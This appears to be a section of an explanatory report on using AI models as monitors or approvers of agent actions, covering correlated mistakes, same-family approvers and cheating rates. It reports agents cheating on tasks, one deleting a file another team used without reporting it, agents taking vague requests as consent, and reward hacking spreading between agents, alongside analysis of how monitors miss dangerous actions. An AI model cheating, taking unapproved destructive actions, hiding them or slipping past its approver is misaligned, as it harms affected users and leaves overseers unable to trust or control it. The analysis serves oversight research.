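In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured how similar models are by how often they make the same mistakes. Models that graded other models' answers gave higher scores to those more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. More capable models also made more similar mistakes. The researchers studied answers to questions, not tool calls, so the size of the effect on an approver is unknown.

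### Whether a weaker model is a safer monitor

AI control sometimes relies on weaker models as monitors, on the theory that they can't scheme. The evidence suggests that they aren't better behaved than stronger models.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one case that auto mode's classifier might have had to judge. An agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. The table gives the average share of runs in which agents cheated, across 25 scenarios.

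| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its successor, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated far more often than the newer Gemini 4 models. The smaller differences mean little because there were only 25 scenarios. For example, the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, and its upper end nearly reaches the GPT-6.2 Sol result. AISI found no relation between capability and cheating in its own tests. Neither set of results gives a reason to expect a model to behave well because it is weak.

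The rates show that a model too weak to scheme can still be unreliable, so a weak monitor needs its own measured miss rate like any other. They don't refute the theory behind weak monitors, which is about ability. A model can take crude shortcuts often and still be unable to coordinate secretly with the agent it watches. Gray Swan also tested models as agents, and a model that cheats on a task may still be a good judge of another agent's command. Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private tests to AI developers, so its independence is limited too.

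### An approver from the agent's own family

Auto mode has one Claude model approve the actions of another, and there is a fair case for this. The developer knows its own models best and can retrain or reconfigure the approver when testers find a gap, as Anthropic did after Apollo's attacks. The user's code and messages don't have to go to another company. A related approver can still be useful, since OpenAI's approver apparently stopped most of the attacks that had fooled OpenAI's agent. A user who insisted on an unrelated approver could easily end up with a worse one.

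The classifier may fail in the same cases as the agent it checks. Given the request "clean up the PR", for example, both took vague wording as consent. A check adds little when the checker reads an ambiguous request the same way the agent did. Models with the same base can also inherit hidden traits when trained on each other's text, which is another reason not to treat their judgments as independent.

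Suppose two approvers each miss 17 percent of dangerous actions, and either can block. If their misses are independent, both miss

0.17 × 0.17 ≈ 2.9 percent

If the two approvers always miss the same dangerous actions, the pair still misses 17 percent. A buyer can't work out from each approver's published miss rate how much their misses overlap. Measuring the overlap requires a test that has related and unrelated approvers judge the same dangerous actions and counts the misses they share.

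Failures can also spread between agents after deployment. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Vaid's agents were doing tasks, not approving them, but the result is a reason to keep other agents' work out of an approver's view where possible. It also means that results from agents with a shared record aren't independent.

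An unrelated model is therefore most useful as an additional checker that can only object, like the model in *Agent libOS*, although another company may then see the user's commands. If there is room for only one approver, it is better to choose it by its measured miss rate on realistic cases than by its model family, because independence does not make up for missing twice as many dangerous actions.
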